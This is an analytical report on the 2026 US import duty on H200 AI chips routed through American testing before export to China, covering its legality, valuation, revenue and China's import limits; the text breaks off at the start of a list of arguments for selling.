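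The duty is 25 percent of the value of the import. It covers these chips when they fall under the listed customs classifications, and computer equipment that contains one of them. For a complete server, it appears to apply to the value of the whole machine. If a server worth $220,000 contained eight H200s worth $20,000 each, the duty would be $55,000, compared with $40,000 for the eight chips alone.

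Importers do not owe the duty on products for:

- data centres in the United States
- repairs or replacements carried out in the United States
- research and development in the United States
- startups in the United States
- consumer products, such as gaming computers and cars, outside data centres
- civilian industrial uses, such as factory robots, outside data centres
- American public bodies

The Commerce Secretary can add further exemptions. The one for data centres covers only facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. That would power about 143,000 H200s at 700 watts each, before allowing for cooling or other equipment. A bank that installed 1,000 H200s in an existing computer room would have to find another exemption or pay the charge. White & Case notes that the instructions did not explain how importers should prove that they qualify.

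American customs law normally offers ways to avoid duty on goods that only pass through the country. The most important is drawback, a refund of up to 99 percent of the duty when the importer exports the goods again. Drawback would have returned nearly all the duty on chips bound for China, but the proclamation does not allow it.

Companies can also store or test goods in a foreign trade zone, which customs law treats as outside the country for most duty purposes, and then send them abroad without paying duty. The BIS rule blocks this route by requiring the tests to take place in the "customs territory" of the United States, which excludes these zones. A third possibility is to import goods temporarily for testing, which customs law can allow without duty. The proclamation leaves that provision in force, but the provision generally does not cover goods imported for sale, and NVIDIA treats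 the duty on licensed H200s as unavoidable.

### The route from Taiwan to China

The two measures work together as follows:

1. TSMC makes the processor in Taiwan, and other companies assemble it into a finished product.
2. NVIDIA applies for a licence to export H200s from the United States to a named customer in China.
3. NVIDIA brings the chips into the United States for testing. They are not for use there, so no exemption applies and it pays the 25 percent duty.
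4. The laboratory tests a sample, and NVIDIA sends the results to BIS.
5. NVIDIA exports the chips to China and gets no refund.

A seller that wants a realistic chance of approval has to send its chips through the United States and pay the duty. Shipping directly from Taiwan would avoid the duty and the extra journey, but the foreign direct product rule still gives the United States control over the export, and BIS reviews direct shipments under a presumption of denial. NVIDIA (2026) told investors in its accounts for the quarter ending in April that the licence requires inspection in the United States, so every H200 shipped under it incurs the tariff.

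The charge depends on both the testing requirement and the duty. If BIS dropped the testing requirement and allowed direct shipments on the same terms, sellers could supply China from Taiwan and pay nothing. If the president removed the duty, the licensing rule would remain, but licences would be free.

Paying the duty does not entitle anyone to a licence, since officials can still refuse an application that meets all the conditions. NVIDIA must also pay before it knows that the chips will reach the customer, so it will have paid even if China refuses to let them in. It can reduce the risk by getting the licence before importing the chips, because the rule allows it to submit the test results later.

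### How much the seller pays

The duty is a percentage of the chip's value when it enters the United States, which may be lower than the price the Chinese customer pays. Suppose NVIDIA declares an H200 at $20,000 and sells it for $30,000. These prices are illustrative. The duty is 25 percent of $20,000, or $5,000, which is 16.7 percent of the sale price. In general:

Effective rate on the sale = 25 percent × customs value ÷ sale price

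The proclamation sets the rate but no special method for valuing the chips. Under general US customs law, the value is normally the price paid in a sale for export to the United States. An H200 bound for China may have no such price, because the buyer is in another country. Customs officials can then use other methods, such as the price of similar imports or the cost of production plus a normal profit.

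The choice of method could make a large difference because NVIDIA earns so much on each chip. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct product costs, was 75 percent in the quarter ending in July 2026. If the H200 had the same margin, a chip that sold for $30,000 would cost NVIDIA about $7,500.

| Illustrative customs value | Duty | Share of a $30,000 sale |
|---|---|---|
| $7,500 (about NVIDIA's cost) | $1,875 | 6.3 percent |
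| $18,000 | $4,500 | 15 percent |
| $20,000 | $5,000 | 16.7 percent |
| $30,000 (the full sale price) | $7,500 | 25 percent |

Trump announced that the government would receive 25 percent of sales, but it would receive that much only if the customs value equalled the sale price. If the customs value were less than 60 percent of the sale price, the new charge would raise less per dollar of sales than the 15 percent arrangement of August 2025. The earlier estimate of $600 million on $2.4 billion of sales in one quarter is therefore closer to a maximum than a forecast.

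So far NVIDIA has paid the duty out of its own profits. In February 2026 it warned that it might not be able to pass the cost on to customers. In its accounts for the quarter ending in July, it reported that it had been "unable to pass along any of the tariff" and did not expect to pass any along on future sales. In the $20,000 example, the buyer would still pay $30,000 and NVIDIA would receive $25,000 after the duty. If the price of the chips does not rise, the charge gives Chinese companies no reason to buy fewer of them. It also gives NVIDIA little reason to stop selling if its costs are near $7,500.

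### Gaps between the licence rule and the duty

Some chips can qualify for a licence without incurring the charge, because the licensing rule sets only upper limits on performance, while the charge applies only within two narrow performance bands.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within the licence limits? | Within a tariff band? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes | No |
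| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes | No |
| H200 NVL | about 13,370 | 4,800 | Yes | No, on its published speed |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 7,700 | No | No |

The H100 is the most important case. Its memory bandwidth is too low for the tariff band, so NVIDIA could bring H100s to the United States for testing and export them to China without owing this duty, if officials approved the licences. American customers have bought the H100 in large numbers, so its allowance under the 50 percent cap could be large. It has the same arithmetic speed as the H200 but slower memory and less of it, which matters more for running finished models than for training them.

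It is less clear whether the duty applies to the H200 NVL, the plug-in card. Its published TPP is below the band's lower limit of 14,000. However, the proclamation bases TPP on the highest speed that the manufacturer claims for the integrated circuit, and the card uses the same basic processor as the faster H200, so customs officials could argue that the faster version's figure applies. NVIDIA has said that any H200 shipped under licence incurs the duty, with no exception for the card.

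A smaller gap exists at the top of the second band, which extends to a TPP of 21,100. A chip with a TPP of 21,050 and bandwidth within the band would incur the duty but be too powerful for case-by-case review.

The duty depends on where the chips will be used, so it can also affect sales to friendly countries. Mayer Brown warns that companies will have to pay it if they bring these chips into the United States before selling them to any foreign customer. If a company in Texas imported H200s, built them into servers and sold those to a German customer, it would owe 25 percent on the chips. A competitor that assembled the same servers in Taiwan could avoid the duty by shipping them directly to Germany, since the testing requirement applies only to exports to China and Macau.

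That puts American server makers at a disadvantage, although the proclamation is supposed to strengthen domestic manufacturing. The Commerce Secretary could fix this by adding another exemption. The company in Texas would owe nothing under the proclamation if its German customer chose the more powerful B200, which is outside both bands.

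## Whether the government may charge for permission to export

Collecting the charge as an import duty has a legal advantage, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows taxes on imports. In several other countries, including Uganda, Malaya and Nigeria, export taxes brought in 10 to 40 percent of tax revenue in the 1960s and 1970s, according to Fortune (2025).

The Constitution's Export Clause reads: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." It binds Congress as well as the president, so Congress could not cure a violation by passing a law. The constitutional case against charging for chip exports has four steps:

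1. The government may not tax articles exported from a state.
2. A charge on exports is a tax unless it pays for something the government provides to the exporter.
3. The chips sold to China are articles exported from a state.
4. The charge falls on the chips because they are going abroad.

The text of the Constitution settles the first step, and Supreme Court decisions largely settle what counts as a tax. Most disagreement is about whether the chips are exported from a state and whether the charge falls on them because of that export.

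### How courts tell a fee from a tax

The leading case on fees is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pace v. Burgess*, decided in 1876. Congress taxed most manufactured tobacco at 32 cents a pound but exempted tobacco for export. To stop people from claiming the exemption and then selling at home, it required a stamp on every export package, which cost 25 cents and later 10 cents. A manufacturer in Richmond, Virginia, sued to recover the cost of the stamps and lost. The court ruled that the stamps paid for a system to prevent fraud, and that their price did not depend on the quantity or value of the tobacco. A 100-pound package and a 500-pound package each needed one 25-cent stamp, although they would have owed $32 and $160 in tax at home.

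In *United States v. International Business Machines Corp* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to two that even a general tax may not fall on goods on their way out of the country. IBM shipped products to its foreign subsidiaries, which often insured them with foreign companies, and the government taxed the premiums under a law that did not single out exports. The court's opinion reviews the earlier cases, some of which appear below.

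| Case | Charge | Outcome for exports |
|---|---|---|
| *Fairbank* (1901) | Stamp tax on shipping documents for exports | Struck down |
| *Cornell* (1904) | Tax on making "filled" cheese, whether for home or export | Upheld |
| *Thames & Mersey* (1915) | Stamp tax on marine insurance | Struck down |
| *Peck* (1918) | Tax on an exporting company's net income | Upheld |
| *Spalding* (1923) | Tax on baseball equipment, due on delivery to the export carrier | Struck down |

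The government may therefore tax a product before its export begins, if it taxes the maker's domestic sales of the same product equally.

In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled that a charge the government called a user fee was a tax on exports. Shippers paid 0.125 percent of the value of cargo passing through American ports into a fund for harbour maintenance, and a shoe company sought a refund for its exports. The justices reasoned that the value of a cargo is a poor guide to how much its owner uses a harbour. They did not rule out a harbour fee that fairly matched exporters' use of the port.

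### The 15 percent arrangement

The 15 percent charge on H20 sales fails this test as clearly as the harbour charge did. An application to export 10,000 chips might take little longer to review than one for 100, but the government would collect 100 times as much. Erik Jensen, a law professor who has studied the Export Clause, told Fortune that the payment was clearly not a user fee and that he could not see what to call it other than a tax. Ilya Somin, another law professor, also wrote on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that it was likely unconstitutional. The White House acknowledged at the time that the legality was still "being ironed out" (Morales, *White House confirms it's still figuring out the legality*).

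The government would have a weak defence if it argued that it was charging for a licence rather than taxing chips. In 1827 the Supreme Court refused to let Maryland get around a similar ban on taxing imports by making importers buy a licence to sell them. The government could also argue that NVIDIA had agreed to pay, but that agreement counts for little if NVIDIA had to agree before it could lawfully trade.

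ECRA separately prohibits charging a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an export licence application. The ban also covers any "other authorization or other request" under the Act's regulations.

On a narrow reading, the ban covers only the cost of applying. Submission, processing and consideration all take place before a decision, while NVIDIA would owe the 15 percent only after making an approved sale. On a broad reading, "in connection with" also covers a payment that an applicant must promise in order to get the licence. Several former officials favoured the broad reading in Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). But one BIS official pointed out that the payment did not appear in the licences. As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no court decision interpreting the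 ban.

The two prohibitions together leave very little room to charge for export licenses. A modest fee to cover the cost of reviewing an application would probably satisfy the Export Clause, as the tobacco stamp did, but ECRA forbids such a fee. A percentage of sales is more likely to fall outside ECRA's wording but much less likely to be constitutional.

Even a payment that escaped both prohibitions would need authority from Congress, which holds the power to tax. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (20 February 2026), the Supreme Court struck down tariffs the president had imposed under an emergency powers law. Six justices agreed that the president needs a clear grant from Congress to impose tariffs, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026), and the government conceded that he has no such power of his own in peacetime. The ruling makes the 15 percent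 arrangement harder to defend, because the administration never issued a regulation identifying a law that allowed it.

### Whether foreign-made chips are exports from a state

The government's best constitutional defence of the 15 percent charge is that NVIDIA could ship the H20 from Taiwan to China without bringing it into the United States. Some court decisions suggest that the Export Clause protects only goods shipped from American soil, but the Supreme Court has not squarely decided the point, according to *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026). Dong, a lawyer at the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, makes the fullest case against both charges.

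The H200 is different because the testing rule requires sellers to bring it into the United States. In the nineteenth-century case *Woodruff v. Parham*, the Supreme Court described an export as something carried out of the country. An H200 shipped from a laboratory in Texas to Shanghai fits that description, wherever it was made.

The government could argue that the framers wanted to protect the products of American states, and that a Taiwanese chip passing through the country is not such a product. This argument has some historical support, since Southern states feared that Northern ones would use Congress to tax their crops. But the government also appealed to history in the IBM case, arguing that the clause should bar only taxes that discriminate against exports, and the U.S. Supreme Court followed the broad wording of the text instead.

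Routing the chips through the United States lets the government collect an import duty on them, but the government can then no longer argue that they were never exported from a state.

### Whether Section 232 allows the duty

Section 232 lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product if the Commerce Secretary finds that the quantity or circumstances of those imports threaten national security. The Supreme Court upheld licence fees on imported oil under this law in 1976, and in *Learning Resources* it described Section 232 as authorising duties. The 25 percent charge thus has a much firmer statutory basis than the 15 percent charge had.

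Critics answer that the duty does not adjust imports in any useful sense. The Commerce Secretary found that the United States depends too much on foreign chips. An H200 that spends a few days in a laboratory before going to China does not increase that dependence, and most of the chips that American data centres rely on are exempt. The BIS rule also requires the imports that the duty is supposed to discourage. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court might see the policy as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs".

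The government's answer is in the Federal Register text of the proclamation, which includes a finding that imports of AI chips threaten national security when they do not help build up the American technology supply chain. Chips on their way to China fit that description. But the finding does not explain how such chips cause harm, and the Commerce Department had not published the underlying report by March 2026.

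A better argument is that the duty rewards domestic manufacturing. NVIDIA would not owe it on H200s made in the United States, so moving production there would save $5,000 a chip if the customs value were $20,000. The Commerce Secretary also recommended imposing broader chip tariffs later, with relief for companies that invest in American production, which would make the H200 duty the first part of a larger plan. But moving production would take years, and the H200 would probably be obsolete by then.

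Courts have traditionally deferred to presidents on Section 232, although a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright*, may have weakened that deference by requiring judges to interpret statutes for themselves. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026) called the possible use of Section 232 to carry out the H200 deal "novel".

### Whether the duty is an export tax in substance

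A valid use of Section 232 would not settle the constitutional question, because Congress cannot authorise a tax on exports. The closest precedent favours the government. Nufarm, a chemical company, imported ingredients from Australia and the Netherlands, made them into a herbicide and exported it to Canada. American law let the company postpone the import duty on the ingredients, and customs officials collected it after the herbicide had left. Nufarm argued that collecting the duty after export made it an export tax.

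The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for customs cases, disagreed. In *Nufarm America's, Inc. v. United States* (Rader 2008), the court reasoned that Nufarm became liable when the ingredients entered the country, and that collecting the money later did not change what kind of duty it was. It accepted that the amount owed could depend on where the finished product went. The chip duty also arises on entry, and NVIDIA has to pay it before exporting anything.

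When Nufarm asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, government lawyers went further, arguing that the export process begins only when the owner hands goods to a carrier for shipment abroad (Garre, Katsas and colleagues, 2008, *Nufarm America's Inc. v. United States*). An H200 arriving for testing has not reached that point. The lawyers also argued that the government has no duty to refund import taxes when goods later leave, which would help defend the ban on refunds for chips.

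The comparison fails in three ways. Nufarm made its herbicide in the United States from imported ingredients, while the H200 that goes to China is the same object that NVIDIA imported. Nufarm chose to process its chemicals in the United States, but a seller of H200s has to bring them there to get case-by-case review. Most importantly, Nufarm paid an ordinary duty on a chemical. Garre and colleagues relied on the principle that exporters must bear the ordinary taxes that fall on all similar property, but the chip duty exempts most similar property because that property stays in the country.

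Critics can also rely on an 1886 case, *Turpin v. Burgess*, in which the Supreme Court read the Export Clause to cover duties on goods "because of their exportation or intended exportation". On that reading, the clause can apply before the goods have begun their journey. The 25 percent charge applies to an H200 bound for Beijing but not to an identical one bound for an exempt American data centre, so it appears to be imposed because of the intended export.

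The exemptions are therefore the biggest weakness in the government's case. If American buyers also had to pay 25 percent on the H200, chips for China would be taxed like everyone else's, and the precedents would strongly favour the duty. The Congressional Research Service notes that the duty may already apply to some chips for domestic use. Payment by the bank in the earlier example, with 1,000 H200s in an existing computer room, would help the government's case. But a few such payments might not persuade a court that looks at how the duty works in practice, and on that approach the critics seem to have the stronger argument.

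### Who could sue

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which means showing a real injury that the government's action caused and that a ruling could fix. NVIDIA could easily show this because it pays the duty. It could ask for a refund, as the shoe company did.

But NVIDIA may not want to win, because officials could respond by refusing licences. In the earlier illustration, it sells an H200 for $30,000 that costs $7,500 to make and pays $5,000 in duty, leaving $17,500. If a court struck down the duty and the licences continued, it would keep $22,500. If officials refused licences, it would get nothing from these sales. Leaving aside legal costs and refunds, NVIDIA would gain from winning only if the chance of keeping the licences were above 17,500 ÷ 22,500, or about 78 percent. If sales to China ended, it would have less to lose by seeking refunds, though it might still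 want licences for newer chips.

Dong lists many other possible plaintiffs. American AI companies could object that the licences help their Chinese competitors, and cloud companies could object that they lose Chinese customers who now buy their own chips. These companies would have difficulty challenging the charge, because the licences cause their injuries rather than the charge. Dong argues that the two are connected because Trump granted the licences in return for the money. But a court might strike down the charge and leave the licences in place, which would not help the companies.

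States could claim that the duty reduces NVIDIA's taxable profit. If NVIDIA paid $600 million and a state taxed 5 percent of its profit at 8 percent, the state would lose $2.4 million compared with free licences. But it would probably collect even less if NVIDIA had no licences. Chinese buyers could sue as customers of a taxed supplier. Dong considers their standing straightforward but expects them to accept any extra cost rather than risk their access to the chips.

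The Texas company described earlier, which imports H200s and sells them in servers to Germany, might be a better plaintiff. It would owe the duty itself and would have no Chinese licence to lose.

ECRA exempts BIS from the usual form of judicial review, so a plaintiff relying on ECRA would also have to show that the agency had plainly broken a clear and mandatory prohibition. Dong thinks the fee ban is clear enough, but the narrow reading makes that less certain. A court could find the broad reading more persuasive and still not consider the violation plain. This restriction does not apply to constitutional claims.

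### Lawsuits and inquiries

In August 2025 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat from Illinois, asked the administration what legal authority it had to demand a share of revenue in return for licences. He complained that the arrangement made American security principles look "negotiable for the right fee", Export Compliance Daily reported.

Two NVIDIA shareholders sued the company in a Delaware state court in January 2026, arguing that ECRA prohibits the payments. They asked for company records, so a victory would not end the charge, but the records could show what officials demanded and what NVIDIA's directors thought of its legality.

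A successful challenge might help only those who sued, as another tariff case shows. On 7 May 2026 the Court of International Trade ruled, two to one, against a 10 percent surcharge that the president had imposed on nearly all imports under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. *U.S. Court of International Trade Holds Section 122 Tariffs Unlawful* (Townsend, Lo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the court granted relief to only two companies and Washington State. On appeal to the Federal Circuit, two businesses urged the judges to uphold the ruling, according to Law360's *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told*. If the Texas server company won a similar ruling, NVIDIA would still have to pay the duty until it sued too.

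### Charges on arms sales

The United States charges for some strategic exports. In a government-to-government arms sale, the Pentagon usually buys weapons from an American manufacturer and sells them to a foreign government. The Arms Export Control Act requires the price to include the cost of administering the sale, which the Pentagon recovers through a surcharge, set at 3.2 percent in 2018. For major equipment, the price also includes a share of what the United States spent on development. If an aircraft cost $2 billion to develop and the Pentagon expected total production of 1,000, a foreign buyer would pay $2 million per aircraft towards development.

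The president can reduce or waive the development charge if a sale would help NATO members, or certain other allies such as Japan and Australia, use the same equipment as American forces. He can also waive it if the charge would probably lose the sale, or if a larger production run would save the American military enough to offset the lost charge. The waivers mainly favour friendly buyers, while the H200 arrangement charges for sales to a rival.

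The arms charges are easier to defend legally because Congress authorised them and the government is the seller. A foreign government pays them as part of the purchase price, and the development charge recovers public spending. NVIDIA developed the H200 largely with its own money, so the government has no comparable investment to recover. Like the unlawful harbour charge, the 3.2 percent surcharge is a percentage of value, and a court might well reject it if the government imposed it on private exporters.

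Companies that export arms pay the registration fee mentioned earlier. The U.S. Code also requires it of companies that only manufacture or import arms, so the fee does not depend on exporting anything. Congress thus required a fee from the arms industry but prohibited fees on licence applications for the commercial goods with military uses that ECRA covers, including AI accelerators.

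## What happened when H200 licences were issued in 2026

In the first half of 2026, the 25 percent charge raised little money because almost no H200s reached China. The United States approved buyers, but the Chinese government kept most of the chips out. NVIDIA did not record substantial sales until the quarter that ended on 25 October, and on 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping.

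### Licences without deliveries

China began restricting the H200 in January, the same month that the United States eased its export policy. Chinese customs reportedly stopped admitting the chip, and officials told technology companies to avoid buying it.

By May the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. None had received any, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds the online retailer JD.com to the list and cites a Financial Times report that each company's licence covered up to 100,000 chips. Ten licences of that size would cover a million H200s. The Center for a New American Security had estimated that the US volume cap would allow about 900,000, so American officials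 may have licensed roughly as many chips as their rule permitted.

On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a committee of the House of Representatives that there had been "minimal exports" so far. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that his answer covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. Kessler had a reason to stress how small the number was, since the committee's senior Democrat was attacking him for approving the licences. But a misleading answer would have been risky, because his department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status. Approvals had continued, and a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms had recently received permission to buy advanced chips from NVIDIA and AMD.

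The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, a tenth of what their American licences reportedly allowed. A few other companies were expecting similar shipments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each. That is a useful number for one company, since DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have the same 16-bit speed as the H200.

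### China's own licensing

Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese companies needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, for each purchase. This in effect made the NDRC a second licensing authority.

In 2026, H200 sales to China were limited by how many chips Chinese officials let in. That number was smaller than the number American officials licensed and the number buyers wanted at the price.

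| Measure | H200s |
|---|---|
| US licences for about ten companies | up to 1,000,000 |
| US volume cap (estimate) | about 900,000 |
| Stock in Hong Kong, early November | about 600,000 |
| Possible total of Chinese approvals, according to a July report | under 200,000 |
| Deliveries to each of several large companies by November | about 10,000 |

A charge has little effect on the quantity sold when Chinese officials admit far fewer chips than buyers want. In the earlier example, buyers want 100,000 chips at $30,000 each and 5,000 fewer for each $1,000 increase in price. Suppose Chinese officials admit only 20,000. If the United States charges $7,500 a chip and the seller adds all of it to the price, buyers still want 62,500 chips, more than three times what they can import, so sales are 20,000 with or without the charge. A charge would reduce sales only if it exceeded $16,000, which would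 raise the price above $46,000.

The import limit also reduces revenue from the charge. With 20,000 sales, a $7,500 charge raises $150 million, compared with about $469 million if buyers could import all the chips they wanted at that price. American officials could not recover the difference by lowering the charge, because a lower price would not increase the number of import permits.

This example treats the Chinese limit as fixed, which may be wrong. Chinese officials might admit fewer chips if they object to paying the American government for them, or admit more as part of a trade deal. The H20's history fits the first possibility, since Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it after the United States asked for 15 percent of the revenue in August 2025. But the United States had cut off the chip without warning that April, so China had a strong reason to distrust the supply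 even without a charge.

### Beijing's reasons

The NDRC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not respond to questions about the import limits, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about the government's reasons comes from unnamed people and from which imports it allowed.

One concern was dependence on American technology. The United States had changed the rules for NVIDIA's chips repeatedly since 2022, and a Chinese company that built its data centres around the H200 would be exposed to the next change. Chinese officials had reason to fear interruptions like the one in November, when NVIDIA decided to stop shipping while it still had American permission.

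Another consideration was the market for Chinese chips. In July Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models. The officials wanted companies to give priority to Chinese processors for inference, which means running finished models. Chinese companies most needed NVIDIA's chips and software for training. Inference is a large market where weaker chips can still be useful, so reserving it gave Huawei and its competitors customers without holding back the companies that develop models.

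China has also raised security objections in public. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden ways to track or control the chip. NVIDIA denied that there were any. Protecting domestic chipmakers explains the 2026 restrictions, which distinguished between training and inference, much better than fear of backdoors does. Officials were willing to allow the H200 for training, which exposes some of a company's most valuable data and models to the hardware. They may still have had separate security rules for government bodies and other sensitive users.

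Chinese companies were short of computing power, and AsiaOne describes the H200 as having capabilities that Chinese alternatives had yet to match. Under the policy, the Chinese government was accepting slower work at its own AI companies for the sake of a stronger chip industry later, and it could adjust the balance by issuing more permits.

### The stockpile in Hong Kong

By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people familiar with the matter. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but it has its own customs system, and goods going from there to the mainland must still pass Chinese customs. A chip can therefore be exported to China under a US licence without reaching the mainland.

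Tom's Hardware reported in August that Chinese regulators had encouraged companies to keep most of their H200 allowance in Hong Kong. This would let companies use American chips without taking business from domestic suppliers in mainland data centres. But Hong Kong did not have enough electricity to run the chips, so most could only be stored. At 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would draw 420 megawatts before cooling.

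NVIDIA probably still owned most of the 600,000 H200s. At an illustrative $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, but the company's licensed sales to China in the October quarter came to $2.4 billion. Selling all 600,000 for that amount would have meant a price of $4,000 a chip. In August, NVIDIA already held around 500,000 H200s, which it had built mostly for Chinese customers before it knew whether the Chinese government would allow their import.

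The shortage on the mainland raised prices there. By the end of October, a dealer was offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000. That was about three times the price a year earlier, or roughly $75,000 more per H200. The 25 percent duty would be at most $7,500 on a chip that sold for $30,000, so scarcity appears to have raised unofficial prices far more than the duty could have. The October price comes from one person's account of an offer, and more expensive server parts may explain some of the rise.

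Other prices were lower. On 21 October, Northwestern Polytechnical University in China named a supplier for two H200 plug-in cards at 437,350 yuan (roughly $65,000) each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment*. The notice did not show where the cards came from or whether the university had received them. The two prices are not directly comparable, because the plug-in card is slower than the version used in eight-chip servers and its price excludes the rest of the server, but both are well above $30,000.

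Companies with import permits may have kept much of the scarcity profit. NVIDIA had been unable to pass any of the duty on to customers, so permitted buyers probably paid far less for H200s than unofficial dealers charged. If so, a permit for 10,000 chips would have been worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and Chinese officials decided who got one.

Buyers also turned to a weaker product. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of NVIDIA's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the US limits, at a total list price of more than $35 billion. That is about $11,700 a card and nearly 15 times the value of the licensed sales in the October quarter. The card is less powerful than the H200, so it probably falls below both of the tariff's performance bands, and because NVIDIA needs no licence to sell it, the company has no reason to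 send it through the United States for testing. The shortage of import permits for the H200 probably did more than the charge to push buyers towards the card. Still, the size of the orders, which may not all be delivered, suggests that a charge on one chip can push demand towards another that carries no charge.

### What the charge can have raised

NVIDIA's licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October give a ceiling for the duty on the chips it sold in those three months:

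25 percent × $2.4 billion = $600 million

The government would have collected less if the customs value was below the sale price, or if the duty did not apply to some of the chips. NVIDIA's figure covers all licensed Hopper data-centre products, including the H100, which falls outside the tariff bands. If a tenth of the sales were H100s, the most the government could have collected would fall to $540 million.

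But NVIDIA owes the duty on entry, so if the chips in Hong Kong were shipped under the January rule, the company had already paid duty on them too. Most of them would have arrived after mid-July, since Kessler testified then that very few H200s had reached Hong Kong or the mainland. The table assumes a sale price of $30,000 and uses the lowest and highest customs values from the earlier illustration.

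| Chips | Duty at a customs value of $7,500 | Duty at a customs value of $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 sold in the October quarter | $150 million | $600 million |
| 600,000 in Hong Kong | $1.1 billion | $4.5 billion |

The two rows may overlap, because some of the chips in Hong Kong could be ones that NVIDIA had sold. On these assumptions, the government may have earned more from chips stuck in storage than from chips that Chinese companies were using. NVIDIA would have borne that cost, with no refund. The stockpile may also be smaller than reported or have taken another route, in which case the second row is too high. Customs receipts for these chips, unlike NVIDIA's sales figures, would show how much the government collected on them.

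Even the highest figure for licensed sales to China in the October quarter is small compared with NVIDIA's reported revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. The licensed sales were about 2 percent of total revenue, which grew by $19.6 billion from the previous quarter.

These results provide little evidence about how a charge affects demand. NVIDIA absorbed the duty, so Chinese buyers faced no higher price, and they could not have bought many more chips at a lower one. NVIDIA still sold chips despite the 25 percent duty, as its high profit margin would suggest. A comparison between the H100 and the H200 would be more informative, because only the H200 is subject to the duty. If Chinese officials treated the two chips alike, a shift in NVIDIA's exports towards the H100 would be evidence that the duty mattered. However, NVIDIA reports a combined figure for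 Hopper products, so any such shift would not be visible.

### The halt in November

On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become NVIDIA's interim chief executive the week before, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the decision was permanent, AsiaOne reported.

NVIDIA's forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter assumed no sales of data-centre computing products in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The company had made the same assumption in August, about a week after news of the first deliveries, and then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips. Leaving China out therefore showed only that the company would not count on Chinese approvals, but Kress's statement that shipments had stopped was a real change.

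China's import limits are enough to explain a pause, since NVIDIA had no need to send more chips to Hong Kong while 600,000 were waiting there. The limits do not fully explain why NVIDIA would stop supplying companies that had permits, unless those permits had run out. In July, the reported total that China might approve was under 200,000 chips. At $30,000 each, the October sales would amount to about 80,000 chips, so permit holders may have been able to buy more.

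American politics had also become less favourable. The United States issued new export rules on 16 November, the day before the announcement. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that on the 17th NVIDIA also announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk. Harvey Jones, the board's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). His remark suggests the board was paying more attention to political risk, but it does not show that this was why the shipments ended. The previous chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued for years that giving up the Chinese market would harm the American technology industry.

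The H200 was also getting old. By November NVIDIA was delivering systems based on Vera Rubin, a design two generations newer than Hopper, and Huawei's best chip of 2025 was already close to the H200 in computing power. A buyer with a licence for 100,000 H200s had less reason each quarter to buy the full number. But age alone is unlikely to have caused such a sudden stop, because dealers on the mainland were still asking three times the previous year's price.

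The charge is the least likely cause. Its rate had not changed since January, and NVIDIA had been willing to pay it a few weeks earlier. But if the company had paid duty on hundreds of thousands of chips it could not deliver, it had good reason not to import more until China agreed to admit them.

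## Whether a charge can make a risky sale worthwhile

H200 sales to China in 2026 were too small to show whether the United States gains or loses by allowing them in return for a charge. Supporters and opponents mostly argue about what would happen if Chinese companies received the hundreds of thousands of chips that American rules allow. They disagree less about the money than about how fast China's own chip industry can grow and what its AI companies would do with more computing power.

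### The case for selling

Most of the arguments for selling came from Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, officials at the Commerce Department and the White House, and David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time of the decision. Together, these arguments rest on five premises.

1. Refusing to sell American chips helps Chinese chipmakers.

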